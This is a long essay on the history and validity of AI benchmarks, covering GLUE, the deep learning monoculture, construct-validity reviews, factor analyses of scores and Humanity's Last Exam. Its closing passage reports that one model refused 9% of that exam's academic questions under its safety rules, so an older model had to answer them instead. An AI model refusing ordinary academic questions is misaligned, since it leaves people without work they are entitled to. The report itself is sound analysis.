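For several years from 2018, almost everyone who proposed a better way to pretrain language models tested it on GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. GLUE combined eight existing datasets into one test of general language understanding. Dehghani and colleagues checked the papers with more than 500 citations on improving such models and found that all of them used GLUE. The statistics of reused test sets don't explain how a benchmark becomes so widely used, or what happens to ideas that do badly on it. Most of the evidence on those questions comes from the histories of particular fields.

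### How GLUE became compulsory

Dehghani and colleagues attribute the widespread use of GLUE, which no conference required, to pressure from reviewers and imitation. Reviewers often complain that a paper did not test its method on some well-known dataset, or that the method is not state of the art on another. Researchers learn that the safe choice is to use the same benchmarks as recent successful papers. Once the papers on BERT and RoBERTa, two of the best-known language models of the time, had reported GLUE scores, researchers introducing a new model were expected to explain leaving them out.

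This account relies on the experience of eight researchers at Google and DeepMind, who did not count actual reviews. It has some outside support from EMNLP, a leading language processing conference, whose organisers told reviewers in 2020 that falling short of the state of the art was not a valid reason to reject a paper. That instruction suggests some reviewers were rejecting papers for this reason. The check of highly cited papers covers only papers that succeeded, so it can't show that papers without GLUE results failed because they lacked them.

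Reviewers can also make a faulty benchmark nearly compulsory. They did this with SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs used in research on whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. Researchers later found that a model could often guess the right label from only one of the two sentences, because the people who wrote the pairs had left telltale patterns in them.

GLUE's tasks may also have favoured one type of model. Dehghani and colleagues count seven of the eight as requiring a model to compare two pieces of text, for example to judge whether they mean the same thing. A transformer can take both texts as a single input and relate each word of one directly to each word of the other, a feature called cross-attention. A model that condenses each text separately and then compares the two summaries has less information to work with. So a transformer's higher score on GLUE might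 come partly from the format of the tasks, and not only from a better grasp of language.

A method may deserve credit for suiting the task, but its advantage doesn't always carry over to practical use. To find the best answer to a question among a million passages, a model that reads question and passage together must run a million times for each question, while a model that reads them separately can process the passages once, in advance.

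Dehghani and colleagues suggest that other, equally practical tasks might have encouraged different designs, such as convolutional networks, which process text through small sliding windows. They did not test this, and convolutional networks did poorly in their SuperGLUE re-rankings, which is weak evidence against it.

### The disadvantage of arriving late

A benchmark also gets harder to compete on as it ages, because earlier entrants have worked out how to score well on it. On GLUE, researchers found that a model did much better on two of the tasks, RTE and STS, if it first trained on MNLI, a larger dataset of sentence pairs. Later papers copied this step, and it became one of the very specific settings known as the "standard GLUE tricks". Many researchers also started from the released weights of an earlier model (the numbers it had learned in training), which saved them an expensive training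 run.

Suppose the accumulated tricks add three points and a new design adds one. If the tricks work with the new design, it scores one point above the record. If they depend on details of the old design, the new one scores two points below the record, and most readers will conclude that the design is bad.

Sobhan Lotfi and colleagues make the same argument about whole research programmes in *Position*. An established method has years of tuned settings, training recipes and software behind it, and researchers must rebuild much of this for a new method before they can compare the two fairly. Their main example is machine translation. Researchers had tried neural networks by 1997, but statistical methods kept scoring best on the benchmarks until the mid-2010s. Neural translation took over only when computers, data and training techniques had improved enough for it to compete almost immediately.

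The example fits their argument, but the neural translators of the 1990s may have lost simply because they translated badly on the computers of the day, in which case the benchmarks ranked them correctly. Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks eventually confirmed the new method, and claim only that it was delayed. Another of their examples is the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce realistic images by trying to fool another. The paper did not claim to beat existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough for the conference. But the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in the field, so reviewers could evidently still recognise a promising idea without a record score.

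### The deep learning monoculture

Koch and Peterson apply this kind of argument to the whole field. They argue that benchmarking helped deep learning win out over other approaches and then left a "monoculture", in which researchers pursue one approach very productively and do little else. Their evidence comes from interviews, archives and counts of publications.

In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers valued other qualities besides accuracy. Many papers included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which made methods that needed little data stand out. The leading theories also favoured methods that were simple or needed little computation. Because data and computing power were limited, several families of methods were about equally accurate, and each was fashionable for a time. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a readable series of questions,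 were popular around 1990, and support vector machines, which had attractive mathematical guarantees, were popular in the mid-1990s.

Koch and Peterson estimated how often researchers published on each family from 1993 to 2018. Work on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, the year after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. Work on the other families stayed level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

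They give several reasons why the field did not move on. If a paper needs a record score, the safest plan is to make a small change to the method that holds the current record. Making a neural network larger and training it on more data reliably raised scores, whereas looking for a new kind of method might yield nothing. A scientist at Apple told them that gains from adding data and computation might shrink, but "at least you are guaranteed". The strategy also suited rich companies. In 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI research, while the US government spent a little over $6 billion.

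An abstract for a later version of the work, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a "symbiosis" between benchmarks and large neural networks. Benchmarks reward accuracy, which these networks are unusually good at. Because the networks are hard to understand, other scientists can't easily judge them by reading about how they work, so the field depends even more on scores.

The drawbacks that Koch and Peterson list are models that nobody can fully explain, heavy electricity use, and a demand for data that invades privacy. Some researchers complained at the time. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy when they accepted an award in 2017. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, replied that avoiding effective methods because no theory explains them yet is like looking for lost keys only under the street light.

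The publication counts show that the field narrowed, but they can't show how much of this was due to benchmarks. Graphics chips and very large datasets arrived at the same time, and Koch and Peterson give both a large role. AlexNet's lead was also far too large to be explained by a quirk of the test. Benchmarks had earlier broadened the field, as when a statistical method beat hand-written rules in DARPA's speech contests.

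Orr and Kang focus on how researchers forget a benchmark's limits, as Highleyman's colleagues did when they adopted his handwriting data despite his warning. Heavy use makes a dataset look well vetted, and a team that builds a better dataset usually has to report results on the old one too.

The Netflix contest shows how a target can go out of date while people are still competing for it. Netflix began streaming films in 2007, a year after the contest opened. It could then see what customers watched, paused and abandoned, so predicting the stars they would give a DVD mattered much less. The contestants were still improving on the task Netflix had set in 2006. Orr and Kang chose their cases because they were striking, so the cases illustrate how this can happen but are poor evidence of how often it does.

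### The case for shared tasks

The most developed defence comes from the Stanford statistician David Donoho. In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), he called DARPA's scheme, combined with a culture of prediction, the "secret sauce" of machine learning.

Donoho extended the argument in *Data Science at the Singularity*. He thinks research speeds up dramatically when a field shares its data, shares its code and competes on defined challenges, all with almost no effort for the user. He calls this "frictionless reproducibility". A researcher can hear of a result, rerun it within minutes, change something and publish the new score, and hundreds of others can then do the same with that version. If any of the three conditions is missing, the process stalls.

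| Missing ingredient | What goes wrong | Donoho's example |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | Nobody has defined the task | Open-ended exploration of data |
| Shared code | Researchers can't build on each other's methods | The Netflix contest |
| Shared data | Researchers have no common dataset | Clinical research on patients |

Part of his evidence is that the recipe worked before deep learning and outside it. Over several decades, shared challenges brought face, fingerprint and voice recognition from poor to human-level performance with older techniques. Biologists have run a contest to predict protein shapes since 1994, and accuracy rose gradually for years before Google DeepMind entered and won.

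Fields without these habits seem to waste a lot of effort. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025), which recommends Donoho's approach to psychologists, cites a large reanalysis of published work in which 38% of the shared code was unusable and only 31% of the analyses could be reproduced. This is good evidence of the problem but doesn't show that contests would solve it, since psychologists could share working code without ranking each other.

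Donoho does not think contests are enough. Random tweaks that happen to suit the test can win a close contest, so he relies on other researchers to inspect the winning method and work out whether it contains a real advance. One of his examples also shows that ease of use can decide which tool a field adopts. Seurat, a program for analysing the genes active in single cells, spread through biology because anyone could run it immediately on their own data. After studying several competing tools, Donoho concluded that this convenience was Seurat's advantage. Within a few meetings, a biologist he worked with went from asking whether to trust it to insisting that nobody would take their results seriously without it. Something very similar happened with GLUE, which is a test rather than a tool.

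Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems defends benchmarks more cautiously. He accepts nearly all the criticisms of them but still thinks that anyone who believes in the progress of AI must admit that they worked. He calls this hindsight more than a scientific lesson. His best evidence is that a benchmark needing little compute could guide work that needed much more. Researchers often tested designs on the tiny images of CIFAR-10 before scaling up the best ones to ImageNet, and later checks found that the two datasets rank popular models in largely the same order.

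### What would have happened otherwise

Donoho nevertheless believes that deep learning did not have to win. Companies put billions of dollars and thousands of highly paid people into it after 2012, and he thinks other methods would have improved similarly with the same support. He points to research showing that a different design, which is easier to explain and needs much less computing power, could have matched AlexNet's gain on ImageNet. If someone had entered that design in 2012, researchers might have built on it as they did on AlexNet.

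So the strongest defender of shared tasks accepts a central part of the lottery claim, that an early win on one benchmark can decide which methods get developed. He disagrees with the critics about how much this matters. The field lost little by developing only one method if several would have worked, but it may have lost a lot if the neglected methods would have been more explainable or cheaper, as Koch and Peterson suspect.

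The ImageNet comparison can't settle whether a monoculture produces knowledge better or worse than open-ended research does, a question Koch and Peterson consider unanswerable. Researchers identified the alternative design in hindsight, and matching AlexNet's first big gain doesn't show that this design would have matched everything that followed. A case history can document mechanisms, such as what reviewers asked for, which steps later papers copied, and where the money went, but it can't show what would have happened if a different design had won in 2012.

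Histories like these also tend to pick out ideas that the benchmarks of their day undervalued and that later succeeded, such as neural translation, and to leave out ideas that lost on benchmarks and deserved to. Working out how often benchmarks were wrong would require a complete list of the ideas that lost, which none of these histories has.

### Recommender systems and Atari games

Fields that never agreed on a common test are the nearest thing to a control group. They are a poor one because they differ from image recognition in many other ways, but they show what researchers do when they can choose their own tests. Dehghani and colleagues call this practice "rigging the lottery", though they think researchers often do it without realising.

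Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, are one example of a field without a shared benchmark. Academic researchers made little use of the Netflix data after the Netflix Prize contest ended. They commonly use MovieLens film ratings and Amazon product reviews instead, but neither has an agreed test set or scoring rule. Some papers hide randomly chosen ratings and ask the system to predict them, while others hide the most recent ones. Hiding random ratings makes the task easier in one respect, because the system can learn from what a user did after the choice it has to predict.

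Papers also use different metrics, and Dehghani and colleagues cite a case in which the same methods changed order when the metric changed. Suppose each of ten users has one hidden film for the system to recommend. System A puts it first on the list for four users and leaves it out for the other six. System B puts it tenth for six users and leaves it out for four. A common metric, recall at 10, is the share of hidden films in the top ten, so B wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Another metric, NDCG, gives less credit for lower places, and tenth place earns about 0.29 points instead of 1, so A wins by 0.40 to 0.17. A company that shows its users a single suggestion should prefer A, and one that shows ten might prefer B. A researcher who built B can report its recall accurately and claim that it is the better system.

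Some of this variety is justified, because companies need different things from a recommender and old records only show how people reacted to what the previous system suggested. But readers can't easily tell which method to use, and a field can appear to progress while each paper reports a win under its own evaluation setup.

Research on Atari games shows that sharing data is not enough to create a shared benchmark. Hundreds of papers have tested game-playing programs on the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games, but they used different rules. Some papers ended a round when the game was over, while others, in some games, ended it when the player lost a life. Some used 49 games and others 57. Some tuned their program's settings once for the whole collection, while others tuned them separately for each game, which gives a considerable advantage. One early paper reported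 its average score and its best run without any measure of the variation between runs.

The Atari games are completely predictable, so a program can score well by memorising one sequence of moves. Researchers added randomness to prevent this, but they did it in different ways, so Atari was in effect several benchmarks. They have since proposed a standard set of rules.

A shared benchmark does not guarantee progress if researchers compare their methods with weak baselines. Research on search engines has had an annual shared evaluation since 1992, yet Dehghani and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes a decade of stagnation in the field, in the early 2000s, to papers that did not compare their methods with the strongest existing ones.

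Companies that build language models today are similarly free to choose which scores they announce. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examined the benchmarks that developers highlight and concluded that these benchmarks serve less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices" for positioning a product in the market.

### Fragmentation in geospatial models

The most detailed study of a field without a shared benchmark concerns geospatial foundation models. These models are trained on large collections of satellite and similar images, and other people then adapt them to tasks such as mapping crops or floods. For *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Isaac Corley and colleagues examined 152 papers published between 2019 and 2025. Language models extracted the details of each paper, one team member checked the cases where two extractions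 disagreed, and five people checked 37 papers by hand.

The 152 papers used 401 benchmarks, an average of 2.6 evaluations per benchmark. The three most popular accounted for 10.6% of all evaluations. Of the 143 papers the team could compare this way, 50 (35%) used none of the ten most popular benchmarks. This is fragmentation, in which papers share too few tests for anyone to compare their results. The number of benchmarks used in just one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025, though some of that rise probably reflects a growing number of papers.

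Papers that did use the same benchmark sometimes got very different results. The team found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, with the same metric and apparently the same procedure. In 47 of them, the highest and lowest figures differed by at least five percentage points, and in 18 by at least ten. One model, CROMA, scored 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another on a test of mapping cashew plantations. Neither paper describes its procedure fully enough to explain the difference.

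The median disagreement was only 0.1 points. Training the same model twice usually changes its score by about a point, so agreement this close suggests that many papers copied the earlier figure instead of running the test again. The team thinks copying also explains some of the large gaps, when a paper reuses a number without noticing that the original used different images or settings. Readers often can't check, because 39% of the papers released no model weights.

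It is also hard to tell why a model did well. Of the 126 papers that named their training data, 94 used a combination that no other paper used. When a paper introduces a new design and new data together, a better score could come from either.

### Why the Gini coefficient misses fragmentation

This field's Gini coefficient of 0.51 is not far below the 0.60 that Koch, Denton and colleagues found for the median machine learning task in 2020 and treated as a sign of concentration. Corley and colleagues, by contrast, wanted their coefficient to rise, as a sign that researchers were settling on a common core, and were disappointed that it had been flat since 2023.

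The two readings can't both be safe, because the Gini coefficient measures inequality between datasets, not the leaders' share of all use. In the earlier example, a task's four datasets had 70, 20, 5 and 5 uses, which gives a coefficient of 0.525 before the correction for small numbers. A field with a hundred such groups, 400 datasets in all, has the same uncorrected coefficient, but each of its most used datasets has only 0.7% of all use, compared with 70% in the first example. The correction separates the two cases, giving 0.70 and 0.53, but only because four is such a small number. Two papers chosen at random from the second field would probably have no test in common.

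Other measures distinguish the two fields. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of squared shares, is 0.535 for the first and about 0.005 for the second. Two simpler measures are the share of use that goes to the top few benchmarks and the share of papers that use any of them. The 10.6% and the 35% are therefore much better evidence of fragmentation than the Gini of 0.51. A count of dataset use that reports only a Gini doesn't show whether a field is concentrated and needs more variety, or fragmented and needs more overlap.

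### A shared core with specialised tests

Corley and colleagues propose that every paper in their field report results on a small shared core of benchmarks, plus extra tests of whatever its model is meant to do especially well. The core would have separate tracks for ordinary satellite images, radar, images combined with text, series of images over time, and finished maps. A model would have to be tested only on the tracks its developers say it can handle. At first, reviewers could look for at least three benchmarks from the ten most used, or from one of the two existing collections, GEO-Bench and PANGAEA.

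They want everyone to run the same testing software, because common data did not prevent the 32-point gap on cashew plantations. They also want papers to mark each comparison score as copied or rerun, and researchers to repeat their main experiments at least three times where feasible. Language model researchers already have such software, but it helps only if they all use the same version in the same way, as the conflicting MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B showed.

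A shared core could become another GLUE. Corley and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed core can narrow research and reward tuning to the test. They propose issuing new versions, holding back data from other places and dates, and leaving room for new tasks. They also warn that the most popular benchmarks are not necessarily the right ones. Many exist because labels were easy to collect in a certain place, and a good score on small image patches may not mean an accurate map. They therefore want the people who use the maps to help choose the core.

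Others argue that the field is young and will sort itself out. The flat trend since 2023 is weak evidence against this, because a Gini can hide changes, but the growing number of benchmarks that appear in only one paper is also evidence against it. Some argue instead that satellite data are too varied for common standards, but the team notes that the worst disagreements were between papers that used the same data, so variety in the data can't explain them.

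Keeping the tracks separate also avoids a problem that the team does not mention. Hardt points out that when a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models can change the order of the best ones. Suppose models are ranked by their average rank over three tasks, and model A beats model B on the first two but loses on the third. A leads, with an average of 1.33 against 1.67. Now add two poor models that finish behind both on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2, while B's are still 2, 2 and 1, so B wins although neither model has changed. This risk grows with the variety of the tasks, and satellite images have very varied uses. With a separate result for each track, a crop-mapping team can look up the one it needs and ignore the radar results.

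## Reviews of whether general-purpose benchmarks measure what they claim

In 2021 Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Emily Bender, Amandalynne Paullada, Emily Denton and Alex Hanna argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no dataset could measure anything as broad as "general-purpose language understanding", which GLUE's makers said it tested. That ability has no agreed boundaries, so nobody can check whether GLUE represents it, whereas a team that maps crops can check whether a crop-mapping benchmark resembles its own fields.

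### The argument against general benchmarks

"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" (Raji et al., 2021) compares benchmarks for general vision or language ability to a museum in a 1974 Sesame Street picture book. The museum claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, but when Grover opens a door marked "Everything Else", he finds himself outdoors. Raji and colleagues argue that the makers of these benchmarks also chose a limited set of tasks and data, then presented it as a test of general ability.

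The argument starts with DARPA's contests, which set narrow, practical tasks such as transcribing speech, so anyone could ask whether the test resembled the job. ImageNet and GLUE kept the contest format but were not designed for a particular job. Fei-Fei Li, who led ImageNet, later called it an "attempt to map the entire world of objects".

A benchmark meant to measure a general ability needs some theory of that ability and a set of tasks chosen to cover it. ImageNet's makers instead took their categories from WordNet, an English word database built for another purpose, so the categories range from particular dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". GLUE's makers asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and dropped those with licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for improvement. Half of the eight remaining main tasks test whether a model can tell if one text follows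 from another. The tasks also require both knowledge of English and open-ended knowledge of the world, so one cannot tell from a low score which of the two a model lacks.

The data are just as specific to particular countries and languages. In a 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Searching in Hindi instead of English would have produced very different pictures for "wedding" and "spice". GLUE contains only English text.

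People use benchmark scores to make claims that go far beyond the tasks tested. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had passed the human score on SuperGLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues worry that companies will use such scores to justify deploying a system, although an average can hide poor results for minority groups. They also quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat.

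Raji and colleagues recommend using benchmarks only for concrete tasks in a stated context, and they do not think a larger general-purpose benchmark would help. For broader questions, they suggest methods such as test items written to cover a list of specific abilities, audits for harm, error analysis, separate results for different groups of people, and ablation tests, in which researchers remove one part of a system to see what it contributed.

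A dataset's being finite does not by itself make their case, because a poll of 1,000 voters can represent millions if pollsters know who the voters are and draw from them at random. The stronger part of the argument is that nobody has a list of all language tasks, so there is no way to calculate a margin of error for eight tasks picked from colleagues' suggestions. The two case studies show that people claimed more than the tests could support, but whether the scores contain any information about wider abilities would have to be measured.

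### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had the same problem with intelligence and personality, which they can't observe directly, and they address it with the concept of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines construct validity for benchmarks as the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical model whose high score lacked validity. The model detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy, but it was mostly detecting chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. A hospital wants to find untreated patients. Adding more test images from the same source would have made the model's score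 more precise but no more valid.

Researchers can look for several kinds of evidence that a test measures what it claims to measure. Convergent evidence means that the test agrees with other tests of the same ability, and discriminant evidence means that it agrees less with tests of different abilities. Predictive evidence means that its scores forecast something outside the test, such as performance at work. The test should also cover every important part of the ability.

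### How often benchmark makers check

Bean and colleagues examined how often papers that introduce language model benchmarks give evidence that the benchmarks measure what they claim. They began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search, then to 522 with a language model, GPT-4o mini. Twenty-nine specialists then kept the 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

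One specialist coded each paper against a fixed list of questions. A second person turned the answers into simpler categories for counting, and the first checked the result. For a random sample of 46 papers, the team carried out the review twice and calculated a Brennan–Prediger kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement. If two coders agree on a share p of the answers to a question with q options, then

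κ = (p − 1/q) / (1 − 1/q)

The coders' agreement score is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for perfect agreement, and it averaged 0.524 over 30 questions. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to agreement on about 76% of papers, so the percentages in the review are rough. Coders probably agreed more easily on whether a paper used a statistical test than on whether its definitions were contested, but the average covers both kinds of question.

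Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Bean and colleagues found evidence of construct validity in 53.4%, but the bar was low, since they counted papers that used real programming problems and papers whose authors suggested that their design better captured what users want. The 53.4% is the share of papers that addressed construct validity, not the share of benchmarks that are valid, and some benchmarks in the other papers may also be valid. Specific checks were less common: 35.2% of the papers compared the benchmark with others of its kind, 32.4% gave a human baseline, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

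The review also found that most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of the ideas they defined were contested, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 17.1% chose any of their questions at random from a defined set. The review found that 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks, so the flaws of a popular dataset can spread to tests that look independent of it. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics contest that students take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how it would handle larger numbers.

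As a worked example, they assess GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. They judge it generally valid as a test of school mathematics because its makers wrote new questions, had people check them, and reported results over several runs. A score is less reliable as a measure of general "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and nobody separated these skills. Models also do noticeably worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because some models had seen the originals in training.

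The review covers only papers at leading conferences, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. It also relies on what authors reported, and some may have checked more.

Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) examined fewer benchmarks in more detail in *BetterBench*, scoring 24, including MMLU, GSM8K and RL Unplugged, against 46 good practices. They drew these practices from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers and researchers. A benchmark earned 15 points for fully meeting a practice, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning it and 0 otherwise. At least two team members scored each benchmark separately and then agreed on the final scores. A third was available to settle disputes but was never needed. The agreed scores do not show how often the reviewers initially differed.

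For 14 of the 24 benchmarks, the makers neither repeated their evaluations nor reported any uncertainty. Seventeen had no easy way to reproduce the original results, and four more provided scripts for only part of them. MMLU had the lowest weighted average score, 5.5, while GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had 11.0. Developers routinely report results on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

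These scores are weighted averages of implementation, documentation and maintenance, and they seem to leave out design altogether. Naming a contact person earns as many points as providing the evaluation code. Reuel and colleagues left out construct validity because judging it would need experts in each benchmark's subject, so the scores don't rank benchmarks by validity. MMLU could therefore have well-chosen questions and poor software, or the reverse.

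Eriksson and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that mainly discuss faults in benchmarking. They found these by starting from Raji and colleagues' paper and following its references and the later work citing it. They read the publications closely, discussed the categories among themselves, and sorted the problems into nine kinds, including weak construct validity. They did not calculate an agreement statistic.

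The review by Eriksson and colleagues started from a famous critique and included only other critiques, so it can't show how common the faults are. It does show that researchers in different fields have found the same ones. One study of four fairness benchmarks, for example, found that they left terms such as "stereotype" undefined. Another compared medical benchmarks with the tasks clinicians wanted help with and found none for the most urgent requests. The review also leaves out some details. Eriksson and colleagues write that only four of the 24 benchmarks in BetterBench came with scripts to replicate the results, but those four had only partial scripts.

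Eriksson and colleagues wrote their review for policymakers, because European law uses benchmarks to help decide which AI models pose a systemic risk. They warn policymakers not to rely on citation counts when choosing which benchmarks to trust. This matters more when research is concentrated on a few datasets, because the most used dataset then looks like the safest choice even if no one has checked it.

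### Scores that rise and fall together

The reviews examine what benchmark makers wrote and did, but evidence from the scores themselves supports the defenders of general benchmarks. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The figure is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. These correlations would be low if each benchmark measured only the quirks of its own questions.

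Psychologists found the same pattern in human test scores in 1904 and developed factor analysis to describe it. In the simplest version, a single hidden quantity g, the common factor, contributes to every score:

xᵢⱼ = λⱼgᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is the standardised score of model i on benchmark j, gᵢ is the model's level of the common factor, λⱼ is how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor, and eᵢⱼ is the part of the score specific to that benchmark. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their λ values. Two benchmarks with λ = 0.9 would have a correlation of 0.81.

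*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. In human tests, the first component usually accounts for 40–60%, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed the scores of 421 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, with hypotheses fixed in advance. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and there was only one factor by the standard statistical rule. Zhu then predicted each benchmark's scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of professional work and multi-step tool use, the plain average of the others explained 77% of the variation.

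This counts against the broadest conclusion of Raji and colleagues, that benchmarks "do not offer meaningful measures of general capabilities". If an average of some tests predicts the results of a quite different test, it must contain information about more than its own questions. But the eleven benchmarks included the other three tests of work and tool use, and Zhu did not try leaving out all four at once. The evidence also comes from recent general-purpose language models, so it can't show that claims about ImageNet were right.

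How much of the variation in scores a single factor explains depends on the models and tests included. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a broad collection of newer benchmarks, and the first component captured about half of the variation. Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% on four tests for models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% for models released from September 2024, when developers began to specialise in long chains of reasoning. The 64% figure rests on four models, so it is weak evidence at most. Earlier studies found anywhere from one factor to eight, partly because they used different rules for deciding how many to keep.

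### What a common factor leaves open

Krakauer separates the statistical fact that test scores are correlated from the theory that a single ability causes the correlation, two ideas that people often confuse. Much simpler processes can produce the same statistics.

Scores on two benchmarks can correlate strongly even if models have no general ability. If developers improved their models' algebra and translation through separate work, and both improved steadily over time, each score would be a shared time trend plus an independent part. If the independent part's variance were a quarter of the trend's, the correlation between the two scores would be 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.80, almost exactly the average Zhu found. Among models released on the same day, the correlation would be zero.

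Zhu tested this by removing the part of each score that release date could predict. The first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The interval for that drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so it is unclear how much of the factor is a time trend. A single factor still dominated after the adjustment, which would not be expected from the algebra and translation explanation alone.

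Model size raises the same question. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed a public leaderboard of open models and found that the dominant factor looked like a stand-in for the number of adjustable weights in a model. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48, according to Zhu's summary. Adjusting for size or date isn't decisive, because larger and newer models may really be more capable in general, in which case the adjustment also removes some of the ability the researcher was trying to measure.

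Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs unrelated tasks, and improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, developers must work on each ability separately, and do so because customers want all of them. Epoch AI found a weaker second component in the scores that favoured tasks in which a model operates software on its own and counted against vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world because it looks like the result of one company's priorities, though the component was only borderline significant.

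In the deep world, a high average is a good reason to expect competence on a task that nobody has tested, but in the contingent world this holds only if some developer has already worked on that task.

A strong common factor also weakens the case that individual benchmarks measure the skills they are named after. A mathematics benchmark that agrees with coding benchmarks almost as well as with other mathematics benchmarks has plenty of convergent evidence but little discriminant evidence, so its score may show that a model is good in general without showing much about mathematics in particular. In Zhu's study, the tests of work and tool use did not form a separate factor. Three factors still predicted hidden benchmarks slightly better than a plain average did, explaining 81% of the variation in the work tests instead of 77%. The gain appeared with linear prediction methods, which fitted best,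 but not with methods based on decision trees.

All these analyses also compare benchmarks only with other benchmarks. Nearly all the benchmarks consist of self-contained tasks that a program can score, so a common factor could reflect general skill at such tasks or a general ability to do useful work. Distinguishing the two requires an outside measure, such as how well people do their jobs with each model, which Zhu's study lacks.

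### Humanity's Last Exam

In January 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark meant to be hard enough to outlast those on which top models already scored near the maximum. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) described it in their abstract as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". In the launch announcement, Scale AI described it as a test of whether AI had reached "world-class expert-level reasoning and knowledge capabilities".

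*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature* a year later, makes more modest claims. It shortens the name to HLE and no longer claims that the benchmark will be the last of its kind. It says a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions, but would not by itself suggest an ability to do independent research or artificial general intelligence. This is much closer to the limited claims that Raji and colleagues asked for. Scale Labs' leaderboard page still describes the benchmark as "the last academic exam of its kind".

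Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions, attracted by a prize pool of $500,000. Before an expert could submit a question, the organisers tested it on several leading models and rejected it if the models got it right. About 70,000 attempts produced 13,000 questions that the models answered incorrectly. Human reviewers cut these to a public set of 2,500, and the organisers kept a private set to check for overfitting.

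This filter makes the low scores at launch hard to interpret. Suppose two equally good models each answer 40% of the candidate questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the organisers keep only the questions the first model misses, that model scores near zero while the second still scores about 40%. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the effect would be smaller, but some of the early gap came from the selection. The makers say the low scores were partly by design.

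The best score on the full set in early 2025 was 8%, by OpenAI's o1. GPT-5 later reached 25.3%. In 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 53%, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. Models have clearly become much better at questions of this kind, but the four scores do not come from identical tests.

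One difference is whether the model can use tools. A web page titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, which summarises Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports scores of 56.8% without tools and 64.7% when the model could search the web and run code. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had found it on such a site. The exam's makers wanted questions that a simple search could not answer, and they later removed some that failed this requirement. A score with tools combines what a model knows with how well it can look things up and calculate. That may be closer to how people use these systems, but it differs from what the exam tested in early 2025.

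The 53% may combine answers from two models. Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions because of its safety rules. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, take over after a refusal. The firm recorded such handovers in about 8% of the tasks in its overall index, mostly on science questions from this exam and similar tests.

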